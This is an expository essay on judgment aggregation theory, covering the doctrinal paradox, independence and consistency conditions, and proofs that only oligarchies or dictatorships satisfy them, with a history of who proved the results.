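# Oligarchies and dictatorships as the only independent and consistent aggregation rules: what voter sovereignty and the Pareto condition contribute

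## Independent and consistent rules: the setting and the conditions

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' answers to logically connected yes/no questions into one set of answers. It grew out of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions in economics and political science, and applies to groups such as courts, tenure committees and electorates. Its central results are impossibility theorems. If a group must decide each question by the votes on that question alone and never give contradictory answers, it cannot use majority voting or almost any other familiar voting method. The main rules left are oligarchies, where the group says yes only if every member of a fixed coalition says yes, and dictatorships, where the group copies one voter.

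### Three judges and a contradiction

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for damages. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (A) and the defendant broke it (B). The judges vote as follows, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| | A: valid contract | B: breach | A and B: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
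| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three judges all accept that a defendant who breached a valid contract is liable, and each applies this law correctly. Two of them find a valid contract, two find a breach, and two deny liability, so the majority answers contradict the law.

This is the doctrinal paradox of the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, and List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, trace it to Kornhauser and Sager's *Unpacking the Court* (1986), an article on whether a court of several judges can be as consistent and coherent as a single judge. Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, objects that the paradox does not occur in that article. He finds it first in a 1992 paper by Kornhauser alone, and then at the center of Kornhauser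 and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993).

Kornhauser and Sager saw a clash between two ways of running a court. The judges can vote directly on liability, or they can vote on A and B and derive the verdict from the law. In the table for the example in Kornhauser and Sager's *The Many as One* (2004), the court's entry under liability is both Y and N. In 1993 they proposed a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and vote on which method to use. The political philosopher Philip Pettit, later with Christian List, emphasized instead the contradiction within the majority's own answers and named it the discursive dilemma. Mongin insists on keeping the two problems apart because the second version erases the distinction between premises and conclusion, which matters to lawyers. The general theory has nonetheless developed from the second version.

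### Issues, agendas and rules

An *issue* is a yes/no question the group must answer. The *agenda* is the set of permitted combinations of answers. For the judges it is {000, 010, 100, 111}, with the answers in the order A, B, A and B; the other four combinations contradict the law. (Writers who start from logic often use "agenda" for the list of propositions under vote. List and Puppe point out that some information separates the two usages, because different lists of propositions can give rise to the same set of permitted combinations.)

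A *profile* consists of one permitted combination from each voter, so three judges, each with four permitted combinations, can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns each profile into one group answer per issue. It is also called an aggregator, aggregation mechanism or collective judgment function.

A rule is *consistent* if the group's answers belong to the agenda whenever every voter's answers do. Failing at a single profile makes a rule inconsistent. Majority voting fails at six of the judges' 64 profiles, those in which one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only A and the third accepts only B. Nehama defends consistency on the grounds that a group, such as a firm, often acts as a single agent, and its credibility depends on behaving coherently.

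A rule is *independent* if the group's answer on an issue depends only on the votes on that issue. Such a rule amounts to a list of functions, one per issue. If two profiles have the same votes on an issue, the group's answer on it is the same in both, so a function of those votes gives the answer. Conversely, any list of functions defines an independent rule. For the judges, we can write the rule as (f, g, h), with f applied to the three votes on A, g to those on B and h to those on the conclusion. Majority voting uses the same function three times, but the definition allows f, g and h to be entirely different.

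Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes the same fact through winning coalitions. Each issue has a list of winning coalitions, and the group says yes exactly when the voters who say yes form a coalition on that list. Three voters form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and each either wins or does not. This gives 2⁸ = 256 possible functions per issue, and therefore 256³, or about 16.8 million, independent rules for three voters and three issues.

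*Premise-based voting* is a natural rule that is not independent. The judges take a majority vote on A and on B and derive the conclusion from the results. At the profile 111, 100, 010, the group accepts both premises and so finds the defendant liable. At 111, 000, 000, it rejects both and finds no liability, even though the votes on liability are the same in the two profiles, with judge 1 voting yes and the other two voting no.

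### Rankings as yes/no answers

Elections among several candidates fit the same setting, because a ranking can be written as a string of yes/no answers. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compared the doctrinal paradox with established results on combining preferences, and writing rankings this way makes the comparison exact. With three candidates a, b and c, take the issues "is a better than b?", "is b better than c?" and "is c better than a?". The answers 111 would put a above b, b above c and c above a, which is a cycle, and 000 would give the reverse cycle. The other six combinations correspond one by one to the six strict rankings, so the agenda is {001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110}, the set of strings whose answers are not all equal.

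| | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1: a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2: b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3: c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. It is the same kind of failure as the judges', because majority voting on each issue leads from permitted answers to a combination outside the agenda. Mongin notes that Condorcet himself treated a preference as the acceptance or rejection of propositions and called the majority's propositions an "inconsistent system". With three voters, the cycle occurs at 12 of 216 profiles.

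Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which founded modern social choice theory, assumes the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the group's ranking of two candidates may depend only on how each voter ranks those two. In the encoding, each pair of candidates is an issue, so Arrow's condition is exactly the independence condition. With s candidates there are s(s − 1)/2 issues.

### Sovereignty, Pareto and monotonicity

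Consistency and independence alone allow silly rules, such as answering 000 to the judges' questions whatever the judges think. Theorems therefore add a side condition. The table below shows several functions on a single issue with three voters. YYN, for example, means that voters 1 and 2 vote yes and voter 3 votes no.

| Group answer | NNN | NNY | NYN | NYY | YNN | YNY | YYN | YYY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
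| Majority | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oligarchy of voters 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanimity rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dictatorship of voter 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse dictatorship of voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Voter sovereignty* holds if, on every issue, some profile yields yes and another yields no. Every function in the table has this property, and a function that always returns 0 lacks it. The property is also called citizen sovereignty, non-imposition or, in Dietrich and List's *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), "responsiveness". List and Puppe use "sovereignty" for the stronger condition that every permitted combination is the group's answer at some profile.

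The *Pareto condition* requires that when all voters give the same answer on an issue, the group gives that answer too, so NNN must yield 0 and YYY must yield 1. This condition implies voter sovereignty, but the converse is false. The inverse dictatorship, which always returns the opposite of voter 1's answer, satisfies voter sovereignty but violates the Pareto condition because YYY yields 0.

Much of the literature calls the Pareto condition "unanimity" or "unanimity preservation", which is easily confused with the unanimity rule. Under that rule, the group accepts a proposition only if everyone does, so YYN yields 0. The Pareto condition does not constrain the result for YYN, and majority voting satisfies it while returning 1 there. Nehama uses the name Pareto to avoid this confusion. A variant in List and Puppe applies only when all voters submit the same complete set of answers. For independent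 rules the two versions are equivalent. Suppose all voters say yes on one issue but differ elsewhere. By independence, the group's answer on that issue stays the same if every voter instead submits a single permitted combination that contains the yes. The variant then requires that answer to be yes.

*Monotonicity* means that extra support for an answer never causes the group to drop it. The parity rule, which returns yes when the number of yes votes is odd, violates monotonicity because YNN yields yes but YYN yields no. With three voters, the parity rule still satisfies the Pareto condition. For independent rules, sovereignty and monotonicity together imply the Pareto condition. By sovereignty, some pattern of votes yields yes. Changing its no votes to yes one at a time never changes the group's answer, so YYY must yield yes. The same argument with yes and no swapped shows that NNN must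 yield no.

An *oligarchy* is a rule under which the group answers yes on an issue exactly when every member of a fixed coalition does, with the same coalition for every issue. On the judges' original votes, the oligarchy of judges 1 and 2 gives 100, because both say yes only on the validity of the contract. The unanimity rule is the oligarchy of all voters and gives 000. A *dictatorship* is an oligarchy with one member, so the dictatorship of judge 3 gives 010. All three outcomes are consistent, because everyone in a coalition accepts "A and B" exactly when everyone in it accepts A and everyone in it accepts B.

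### Why anyone asks for independence

Dietrich and List give the most developed argument, which concerns strategic voting. A committee will grant tenure if and only if the candidate is good at both teaching and research, and its members' opinions are again 111, 100 and 010. Under premise-based voting the candidate gets tenure. Member 3 thinks the candidate is good at research but not at teaching, and so opposes tenure. If member 3 dishonestly votes no on research as well, only one of the three members supports that premise, and the candidate does not get tenure.

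They call a rule *manipulable* if, at some profile, a voter who disagrees with the group's answer on an issue could change it to match their own by submitting different answers, perhaps on other issues. They prove that, when voters may submit any permitted combination of answers, the non-manipulable rules are exactly those that are independent and monotonic.

Under an independent and monotonic rule, a voter can influence the group's answer on an issue only by voting on that issue, and voting against one's own opinion never helps that opinion win. If a rule is not independent, there are two profiles with the same votes on some issue but different group answers on it. If we move from one profile to the other by changing one voter's answers at a time, the group's answer on the issue flips at some step, although the voter who changed gave the same answer on it before and after. One of the two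 group answers goes against that voter, who can therefore reverse it by misreporting opinions on other issues. If a rule is independent but not monotonic, some voter can turn the group's yes into a no by switching from no to yes, so an opponent of the proposition can gain by voting for it.

The theorem concerns opportunities to manipulate, which Dietrich and List distinguish from incentives. Member 3 gains only if they care about the tenure decision and not about whether the committee judges the research correctly. For voters who care about the group's answers on the premises, premise-based voting is strategy-proof. If all voters care only about the outcome, premise-based voting produces the same judgments in equilibrium as a direct vote on the conclusion. The case for independence is therefore strongest in groups whose members want a particular result and care little about the reasons on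 record.

Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, identifies independence as one of two central axioms for preventing an agenda setter from reversing a collective answer by adding or removing other propositions. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, accepts this point but adds, citing Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, that the choice of language for stating the propositions can still influence the result.

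Nehama's other reasons are practical. Independent rules are easy to compute and to explain to the public. A group may take its decisions at different meetings or through different representatives, so it is unreasonable to make the outcome on one issue depend on the votes on another. Sometimes a group must choose its method before it knows which issue will come up.

### The objection from reasons

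The legal scholar Bruce Chapman and the economist Philippe Mongin object to independence because a group that follows it discards its members' reasons. Mongin (2008), in *Factoring out the impossibility of logical aggregation*, calls this objection "a charge of irrationality". His example is a compound of two unrelated propositions, that the budget should balance or marijuana should be legal, or both. To decide what society should think of the compound, one ought to know what each person thinks of each part, but an independent rule uses only the votes on the compound. Likewise, in the judges' case, two judges accept each premise in the profile 111, 100, 010 and only one does in 111, 000, 000, but an independent rule must give the same verdict on liability in both because each judge's vote on liability is the same.

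Mongin concedes that resistance to manipulation is the best defense of independence. He proposes keeping independence for atomic propositions, which are not built out of others, and dropping it for compounds. This works well on the judges' agenda, where premise-based voting is consistent and never overrules a unanimous verdict of no liability. If all the judges reject the conclusion, each accepts at most one of the two premises, so the premises cannot both win a majority. But if there are three premises, and each of three judges rejects a different one and accepts the other two, every premise wins two to one and the group accepts a conclusion that all three judges reject. Mongin proves that on sufficiently rich agendas, the weakened independence and the Pareto condition on every proposition together force a dictatorship again. He blames the Pareto condition, since voters can agree on a compound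 for incompatible reasons.

Premise-based voting has a further drawback when the judges also vote on the legal rule as a fourth proposition. List and Puppe observe that any three of the four propositions can then serve as the premises, and that each choice leads to a different set of collective answers from the same votes.

In reply to Chapman and Mongin, Nehama concedes that the impossibility theorems can themselves count as evidence against independence, since they show how badly it conflicts with the more natural demand for consistency. But Nehama maintains that many real situations justify independence, and that one can measure the trade-off between the two conditions instead of abandoning either. List and Puppe, who offer the manipulation argument as an "instrumental" justification, also have reservations about independence. The objection seems to me decisive against treating independence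 as a requirement of rationality. Some groups still have good reason to want it as a safeguard, and the theorems show precisely what they must give up to have it.

### The two results

For the judges' agenda, {000, 010, 100, 111}, every independent and consistent rule that satisfies voter sovereignty is the oligarchy of some non-empty coalition. The proof rests on how the winning coalitions for the two premises overlap. Nehama also lists the independent and consistent rules that sovereignty excludes. These are the rule that always answers 111 and the rules that always answer no on one premise and on the conclusion, and treat the other premise in any way. With three judges, 519 of the 16.8 million independent rules are consistent. Only seven of the 519 satisfy sovereignty: three dictatorships, three two-member oligarchies and the unanimity rule.

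This holds only if the judges do not vote on the law itself. Dietrich and List include the law among the propositions under vote, and in that setting even sovereign, non-manipulable rules are dictatorships. Suppose judge 1 accepts the law and A but rejects B and liability, while judge 2 rejects the law and A but accepts B and liability. The oligarchy of the two rejects all four. This is inconsistent, because the law is that liability holds exactly when A and B both do, and anyone who rejects A, B and liability must accept that law.

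For strict rankings of three or more candidates, the side condition is the Pareto condition. Every independent and consistent rule that satisfies it is a dictatorship, which is Arrow's theorem. Larger oligarchies fail because they can produce cycles. If voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c (110) and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a (001), the oligarchy of the two gives the cycle 000. Voter sovereignty would be too weak a side condition because it allows the inverse dictatorship, which is consistent because the reverse of a ranking is also a ranking. Mongin notes in the 2008 paper that Robert Wilson's extension of Arrow's theorem does without the Pareto condition but needs a separate premise to exclude the inverse dictatorship. The judges' case needs no such premise because the reverse of 010 is 101, which is inconsistent, since the defendant would be liable without a breach.

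## Why only oligarchies survive when one issue is the conjunction of the others

For the judges' agenda, consistency comes down to a single equation. Take an independent rule (f, g, h), with one function per issue as before. Write x for the list of votes on A, one entry per voter, and y for the list of votes on B. A voter accepts "A and B" exactly when they accept both premises, so the votes on the conclusion form the list x∧y, which has a 1 wherever x and y both have a 1 and a 0 everywhere else. If x = 110 and y = 101, for example, then x∧y = 100. A voter may combine either answer on A with either answer on B, so any pair of lists can occur. The rule is therefore consistent if and only if

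h(x∧y) = f(x)∧g(y) for all lists x and y.

### All the solutions

Nehama lists every solution for a finite number of voters. A rule (f, g, h) is consistent in exactly these cases:

- f and h always return 0, and g is any function whatever;
- g and h always return 0, and f is any function whatever;
- f, g and h are one and the same function, the oligarchy of some coalition.

The coalition in the last case may be empty. An empty coalition has no member to vote no, so its oligarchy always returns 1 and the group always answers 111.

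With n voters there are 2ⁿ coalitions and 2^(2ⁿ) functions from lists of votes to answers. The number of consistent rules is therefore 2 × 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 + 2ⁿ. The formula subtracts 1 because the rule that always answers 000 falls under both of the first two cases. For three judges it gives 256 + 256 − 1 + 8 = 519 consistent rules. For five it gives 8,589,934,623, of which only 31 are oligarchies of a non-empty coalition.

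We already know that oligarchies are consistent. The equation also holds when h and either f or g always return 0, because both sides are then 0. We still have to show that the equation has no other solutions.

### The proof

Write u for the list in which everyone votes yes. Combining any list with u leaves it unchanged, so x∧u = x. Putting y = u in the equation, and then x = u, gives

h(x) = f(x)∧g(u) and h(y) = f(u)∧g(y).

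In the judges' terms, if all of them find a breach, their votes on liability are the same as their votes on the contract.

Suppose first that f always returns 0. Then the right side of the original equation is always 0. Any list z can be the votes on the conclusion, since z = z∧z, so h also always returns 0, and g can be any function. Likewise, if g always returns 0, then h always returns 0 and f can be any function.

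Now suppose that neither f nor g always returns 0. Then f and g each return 1 on some list, and h must return 1 on the combination of the two lists. The first formula would make h always 0 if g(u) were 0, so g(u) = 1, and by the same reasoning f(u) = 1. The two formulas then reduce to h = f and h = g. Consistency therefore forces the group to treat the three issues alike, so this does not have to be assumed.

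That leaves one function f with f(x∧y) = f(x)∧f(y). If coalition S votes yes on A and T votes yes on B, the voters who accept the conclusion are those in S ∩ T. So the equation means that S ∩ T is a winning coalition of f if and only if S and T both are.

The whole electorate wins, because f(u) = 1. The overlap of two coalitions S and T wins exactly when both S and T win. So if S wins, any coalition T that contains S also wins, because S ∩ T = S. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties a *filter*, though many also require that it exclude the empty set.

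Finally, a finite electorate has only finitely many coalitions. Intersect all the winning ones, one after another. Each overlap along the way wins, so the last one, M, wins too. Since M lies inside every winning coalition and every coalition that contains M wins, the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain M, which makes f the oligarchy of M. (With infinitely many voters this last step can fail, a point that returns with rankings.)

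The overlap condition also explains why raising the threshold does not make majority voting consistent. Suppose 100 voters accept a proposition only if at least 99 of them vote yes. One voter rejects only A, another rejects only B, and the other 98 accept both. A and B each get 99 votes and pass, but their conjunction gets 98 and fails. Any threshold short of unanimity has the same problem, because two different coalitions that just reach the threshold have too few members in common to reach it.

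Nehama finishes the proof by looking at single voters instead of coalitions. Suppose voter i sometimes matters, meaning that for some list y, f(y) changes when i switches. Suppose also that i votes no in some list x with f(x) = 1. Since i rejects A in x, i rejects the conclusion however they vote on B, so x∧y is the same before and after the switch. But f(x)∧f(y) changes, because f(x) = 1, so the equation fails in one of the two situations. So any voter who ever matters has a veto. The coalition M consists of the voters who matter. If they all vote yes, the remaining votes make no difference and the result is f(u) = 1. The coalition argument is shorter, but Nehama's can be made numerical, and the approximate version of the theorem depends on that.

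### Rules that fix an answer in advance

The first two cases on Nehama's list make up nearly all the consistent rules. Suppose f and h always return 0. However its members vote, the group finds that there was no valid contract and that the defendant is not liable. Its answers are then 000 or 010, depending on what it decides about the breach, and the agenda permits both. So g can be any rule, including majority voting, the parity rule or an inverse dictatorship.

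Such a rule is a *certificate rule*. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) calls rules like this "certificate type" and contrasts them with rules of "dictatorial type". The certificate is the set of answers fixed in advance, which guarantees a permitted result whatever happens on the other issues. On the judges' agenda, a no on A and a no on the conclusion form a certificate, and so do a no on B and a no on the conclusion. A no on A alone is not a certificate, because the group could still say yes to the conclusion. The only certificate that contains a yes on the conclusion is yes on all three issues (111). It gives the always-yes rule, which is both a certificate rule and the oligarchy with no members.

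Certificate rules are sometimes reasonable. For example, a court bound by an earlier ruling that the contract was void can, without risking inconsistency, take a majority vote on whether the defendant's conduct would have been a breach. But under a certificate rule, the judges' votes cannot decide liability.

### How much sovereignty the theorem needs

Nehama excludes the certificate rules by requiring voter sovereignty on every issue. Checking the cases one issue at a time shows that a much weaker requirement is enough.

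| Issues on which sovereignty holds | Consistent rules left | Number for three judges |
|---|---|---|
| None required | All of Nehama's cases | 519 |
| A | Non-empty oligarchies; any non-constant f with g = h = 0 | 261 |
| B | Non-empty oligarchies; any non-constant g with f = h = 0 | 261 |
| A and B | Non-empty oligarchies | 7 |
| The conclusion | Non-empty oligarchies | 7 |

Sovereignty on the conclusion suffices by itself. If h returns 1 on some list, the two cases with h = 0 are ruled out, so f = g = h is an oligarchy. If h also returns 0 on some list, its coalition is not empty. Sovereignty on both premises also suffices. Since f and g each return 1 on some list, only oligarchies remain, and since each returns 0 on some list, the always-yes rule is excluded.

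Voter sovereignty on only one premise is not enough to force an oligarchy. For example, the judges could decide by majority vote whether there was a valid contract (issue A) and always answer no on breach and liability. The votes then determine the answer on A, and the only possible results are 000 and 100, both of which are permitted.

The condition can be weakened to require only that the group answers 111 at one profile and something else at another. The first requirement excludes every rule that always denies liability, and the second excludes the rule that always answers 111. Every non-empty oligarchy meets both requirements, so no weaker condition would single out the oligarchies.

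The proof yields the Pareto condition without assuming it. The first half, that a unanimous yes yields yes, is the equation f(u) = 1. The second half is that a unanimous no yields no. Let o be the list in which everyone votes no. Since o∧x = o, the equation gives f(o) = f(o)∧f(x) for every x. If f(o) were 1, then f(x) would be 1 for every x, and the group could never say no. So f(o) = 0. Monotonicity follows too, because every coalition that contains a winning one also wins. Voter sovereignty and the Pareto condition therefore leave the same rules, which explains why the side condition for the conjunction agenda is the Pareto condition in the 2010 workshop version of Nehama's paper and voter sovereignty in the later version.

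### Five voters and three oligarchs

Suppose five voters use the oligarchy of voters 1, 2 and 3.

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (member) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 2 (member) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 3 (member) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of yes votes | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Group answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each premise has four supporters and one opponent. Voter 4's objection to A has no effect, but voter 3's objection to B makes the group reject both B and the conclusion. If voter 3 answered 000 and the other four all answered 111, the group would answer 000. One member of the oligarchy can therefore block a yes on every issue at once, but a yes on any issue requires all three members.

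Nehring and Puppe build this asymmetry into their definition of an oligarchy in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation* (2007), which studies agendas whose premises determine the conclusions. An oligarchic rule has a *default* answer to each issue, which the group adopts whenever at least one member of the oligarchy submits it. On the judges' agenda the default is 000, so the group answers 1 on an issue only if every member of the oligarchy does.

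The group can also adopt the default when no member submits it. If voter 1 answers 100, voter 2 answers 010 and voter 3 answers 111, then voter 2 blocks A and voter 1 blocks B, so the group answers 000 even though every member of the oligarchy accepts at least one premise.

A larger oligarchy says yes less often. If each voter picks one of the four permitted combinations at random, a dictator accepts the conclusion with probability 1/4, an oligarchy of three with probability 1/64, and an oligarchy of all five voters with probability 1/1024.

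### What equal treatment leaves

Many groups want their rule to be *anonymous*, meaning that the result stays the same if voters swap answers. An oligarchy that includes some but not all voters is not anonymous. In the example, the result would change if voters 3 and 4 swapped answers, because voter 4's rejection of A would then come from a member. Among the non-empty oligarchies, only the unanimity rule is anonymous.

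Nehring and Puppe present this as a possibility result, because on many other agendas no anonymous rule meets their conditions. It is of little help to a court, because under the unanimity rule a single judge out of nine can prevent the court from finding that a contract existed, that the defendant broke it, or that the defendant is liable.

### More than two premises

List and Pettit give an example in which majority voting fails because each of three voters rejects a different premise. Three workers will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Worker 1 doubts only that the device is effective, worker 2 only that the danger is serious, and worker 3 only that the loss is bearable. An oligarchy of workers 1 and 2 is consistent, since it accepts that the loss is bearable but rejects the other two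 premises and the sacrifice.

Nehama proves the classification for any number m of premises. A rule uses functions f₁, …, fₘ to decide the premises and a function h to decide their conjunction. It is consistent exactly when either all m + 1 functions are the same oligarchy, or h and at least one fⱼ always return 0, in which case the other functions can be anything.

The proof changes little. Suppose none of the fⱼ always returns 0. Then each premise has a list of votes on which its function returns 1, and combining these lists gives a list on which h returns 1. If f₁(u) were 0, let everyone accept the first premise and let the votes on every other premise be the same list z. The votes on the conclusion are then also z, so h(z) = 0. This holds for every z, which contradicts the fact that h sometimes returns 1. So f₁(u) = 1, and likewise for the other premises. Now let the votes on one premise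 be arbitrary and let everyone accept the rest. The votes on the conclusion match the votes on that premise, so h equals each fⱼ in turn. Call this common function f. If the votes on two premises are arbitrary lists x and y and everyone accepts the rest, we again get f(x∧y) = f(x)∧f(y), and the coalition argument applies unchanged.

Sovereignty on the conclusion alone is still sufficient, but sovereignty on the premises must now cover all m of them. The three workers could take majority votes on whether the danger is serious and whether the device is effective, and always answer no on the third premise and the conclusion. This rule would be consistent and sovereign on two of the three premises, but it would not be an oligarchy. For three voters and three premises, 195,849 of the roughly 4.3 billion independent rules are consistent, and again only seven of these are non-empty oligarchies.

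The restriction comes entirely from combining separate lists of votes. With a single premise, the conclusion repeats the premise, the equation becomes h(x) = f(x), and every function satisfies it, including majority voting.

### Who proved it

The literature disagrees about whom to credit for the result that the only non-constant solutions of f(x∧y) = f(x)∧f(y) are the oligarchies. Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, attribute it to List and Pettit. But List and Pettit's 2002 article proves a different theorem, that no rule that is both anonymous and *systematic* always gives complete and consistent answers. A systematic rule applies the same function to every proposition. In their setting the propositions include negations, so the group must treat "not liable" exactly as it treats "liable".

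The proof uses one profile. Voter 1 accepts both premises, voter 2 only the first and voter 3 only the second, while any further voters alternate between accepting both and rejecting both. If the number of voters is odd, the first premise, the second premise and the negation of the conclusion all have equal support, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent, and so is accepting none, because the group must then accept the conclusion while rejecting the premises. If the number is even, the conclusion and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

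No non-empty oligarchy satisfies List and Pettit's conditions, so this cannot be a characterization of oligarchies. A dictatorship is not anonymous when there are two or more voters. An oligarchy with two or more members is not systematic, because one member can make the group reject a proposition but cannot make it accept one. List and Pettit discuss accepting only what everyone accepts, but in their version the group leaves a question open when its members disagree. Under the unanimity rule, the group answers no.

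List and Pettit also ask, in a footnote, whether the impossibility would persist if the group had to apply the same function only to propositions of the same logical form. It does not persist on the judges' agenda, because the unanimity rule is anonymous and consistent, and it applies one function to A and B and another to their negations.

Pauly and van Hees (2006) then gave up anonymity in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation* and concluded that only dictatorships remain if the group decides each proposition by the votes on it. This does not contradict the existence of oligarchies because, as Nehring and Puppe explain, Pauly and van Hees assume either systematicity or a much richer agenda, one that contains both "A and B" and "A or B" for any two premises. Nehring and Puppe also credit them with observing that the unanimity rule is consistent on agendas like the judges' and that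 some voter must have a veto there. That comes close to the oligarchy theorem but does not show that the voters with a veto can jointly bring about a yes.

Nehring and Puppe proved the full result, and a preliminary version of their paper circulated in May 2004. They show that on the judges' agenda, and on others of its type, every independent and monotonic rule that can produce every permitted combination of answers is an oligarchy. Their proof also uses winning coalitions. They take a minimal set of answers that cannot all hold together, such as yes to A, yes to B and no to the conclusion, and show that if we pick one winning coalition for each answer, those coalitions must share a member. Otherwise every voter could reject at least one of the three answers, and so vote consistently, while the group accepted them all.

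Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman were working on the same problem. They presented a paper on it in Marseille in July 2004, and the work led to *Aggregation of binary evaluations for truth-functional agendas* (2009). Nehring and Puppe refer readers to Dokow and Holzman's 2005 manuscript for a treatment of agendas that does not assume monotonicity. Nehama calls the classification for conjunctions a direct corollary of the work of both pairs, and writes out a proof that also covers the certificate rules. Both pairs therefore deserve credit for the oligarchy theorem. List and Pettit proved the first formal impossibility theorem in the field.

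## Why only dictatorships survive when candidates are ranked

The conjunction proof relied on the fact that a voter's answers on the premises determine the answer on the conclusion. With rankings, a voter's answers on two issues don't always determine the answer on the third. Take the issues "is a better than b?", "is b better than c?" and "is c better than a?". A voter who answers yes to the first two must answer no to the third. But a voter who ranks b below both a and c answers yes to the first and no to the second, and can still rank a and c either way.

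Write x, y and z for the lists of votes on the three issues. They come from actual rankings exactly when no voter gives the same answer three times. An independent rule (f, g, h) is therefore consistent if and only if

f(x), g(y) and h(z) are never all equal, whenever no voter gives three equal answers in x, y and z.

Arrow's theorem for three candidates adds the Pareto condition and concludes that f, g and h all copy the same voter.

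### The proof

Let x be any list of votes, and let ¬x be the list with every vote reversed. Suppose the votes on "a over b" are x and the votes on "b over c" are ¬x. Every voter then has one yes and one no, so the list z of votes on "c over a" can be anything. By the Pareto condition, h returns 0 when everyone votes no and 1 when everyone votes yes. If f(x) and g(¬x) were equal, we could choose a unanimous z so that h(z) matched them, and the group's preferences would form a cycle. So f(x) and g(¬x) always differ.

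The same argument shows that g(¬x) and h(x) always differ. There are only two possible answers, so f(x) = h(x). Repeating this around the three issues gives f = g = h, so f(x) and f(¬x) always differ. Exactly one of any coalition and its complement therefore wins.

Next, suppose that coalitions S and T both win. Let S be the voters who put a over b, let T be the voters who put b over c, and let everyone outside S ∩ T put c over a. Voters in both coalitions answer 110, those only in S answer 101, those only in T answer 011, and those in neither answer 001, so every voter has a proper ranking. The group accepts "a over b" and "b over c", so it must reject "c over a". This means the complement of S ∩ T loses, so S ∩ T wins.

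The Pareto condition also implies that the empty coalition loses. If S wins and T contains S, the complement of T has no voter in common with S. The complement cannot win, because its overlap with S would then be an empty winning coalition. So T wins.

The winning coalitions thus form a filter, as they did for the judges, but now they form an *ultrafilter*: for every coalition, either it or its complement wins, but not both. As before, if the electorate is finite, the winning coalitions are exactly those that contain a smallest one, M. Suppose M had more than one member, and let i be one of them. The coalition {i} would lose because it lacks the other members of M, and the coalition of everyone except i would lose because it lacks i. But these coalitions are complements, so one of them must win. Hence M has a single member, and f is that voter's dictatorship.

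The extra property arises because a group that rejects "a over b" must accept "b over a", so it cannot use rejection as a default the way the judges' oligarchies do. In *Graph Aggregation*, Endriss and Grandi (2016) find the same two levels when voters submit directed graphs, of which rankings are one type. Some graph properties are preserved only by oligarchies, and slightly stronger assumptions about the properties leave only dictatorships.

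### Dropping the Pareto condition

The proof used the Pareto condition for two purposes. The first paragraph needed each function to return both answers, which is just voter sovereignty, and the argument about larger coalitions needed the empty coalition to lose.

If we assume only voter sovereignty, exactly one of the empty coalition and the whole electorate still wins. If the whole electorate wins, the earlier proof still works. If the empty coalition wins, we consider the reversed rule, which negates all three of the group's answers. This rule is consistent, because three answers that are not all equal remain so after negation. The empty coalition loses under the reversed rule, so by the same proof that rule is a dictatorship, and the original rule is an inverse dictatorship.

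Now suppose sovereignty fails because one function, say h, always returns 0. Any two lists x and y can occur together, since each voter can pick a third answer that avoids three equal ones. So f(x) and g(y) can't both be 0 for any x and y, which means that either f always returns 1 or g does. The same reasoning applies with 0 and 1 exchanged.

This gives the complete list for three candidates, which Mossel (2009), in *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity*, proved as part of a more general theorem. A rule is independent and consistent exactly when one of the following holds:

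- it is a dictatorship;
- it is an inverse dictatorship;
- the group's answer is always yes on one of the three issues and always no on another, while any function whatever decides the third.

Certificate rules are the last kind. The two fixed answers always involve the same candidate and put that candidate at the top or the bottom. If the group always puts a over b and never puts c over a, then a comes first and the voters are free to decide between b and c, by majority if they like. A hiring committee uses such a rule if it has two applicants and always ranks "leave the post empty" last.

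With n voters there are 6 × 2^(2ⁿ) − 6 + 2n such rules. There are six ways to choose which issue is always yes and which is always no, and 2^(2ⁿ) functions for the remaining issue. This product counts the six completely constant rules twice, so we subtract 6, then add the 2n dictatorships and inverse dictatorships. For three voters the total is 1,536 out of 16.8 million.

| Side condition | Consistent rules left | Number for three voters |
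|---|---|---|
| None | The full list | 1,536 |
| Monotonicity | Dictatorships; rules with a fixed yes, a fixed no and a monotonic third function | 117 |
| Voter sovereignty | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | 6 |
| Sovereignty and monotonicity | Dictatorships | 3 |
| Pareto condition | Dictatorships | 3 |

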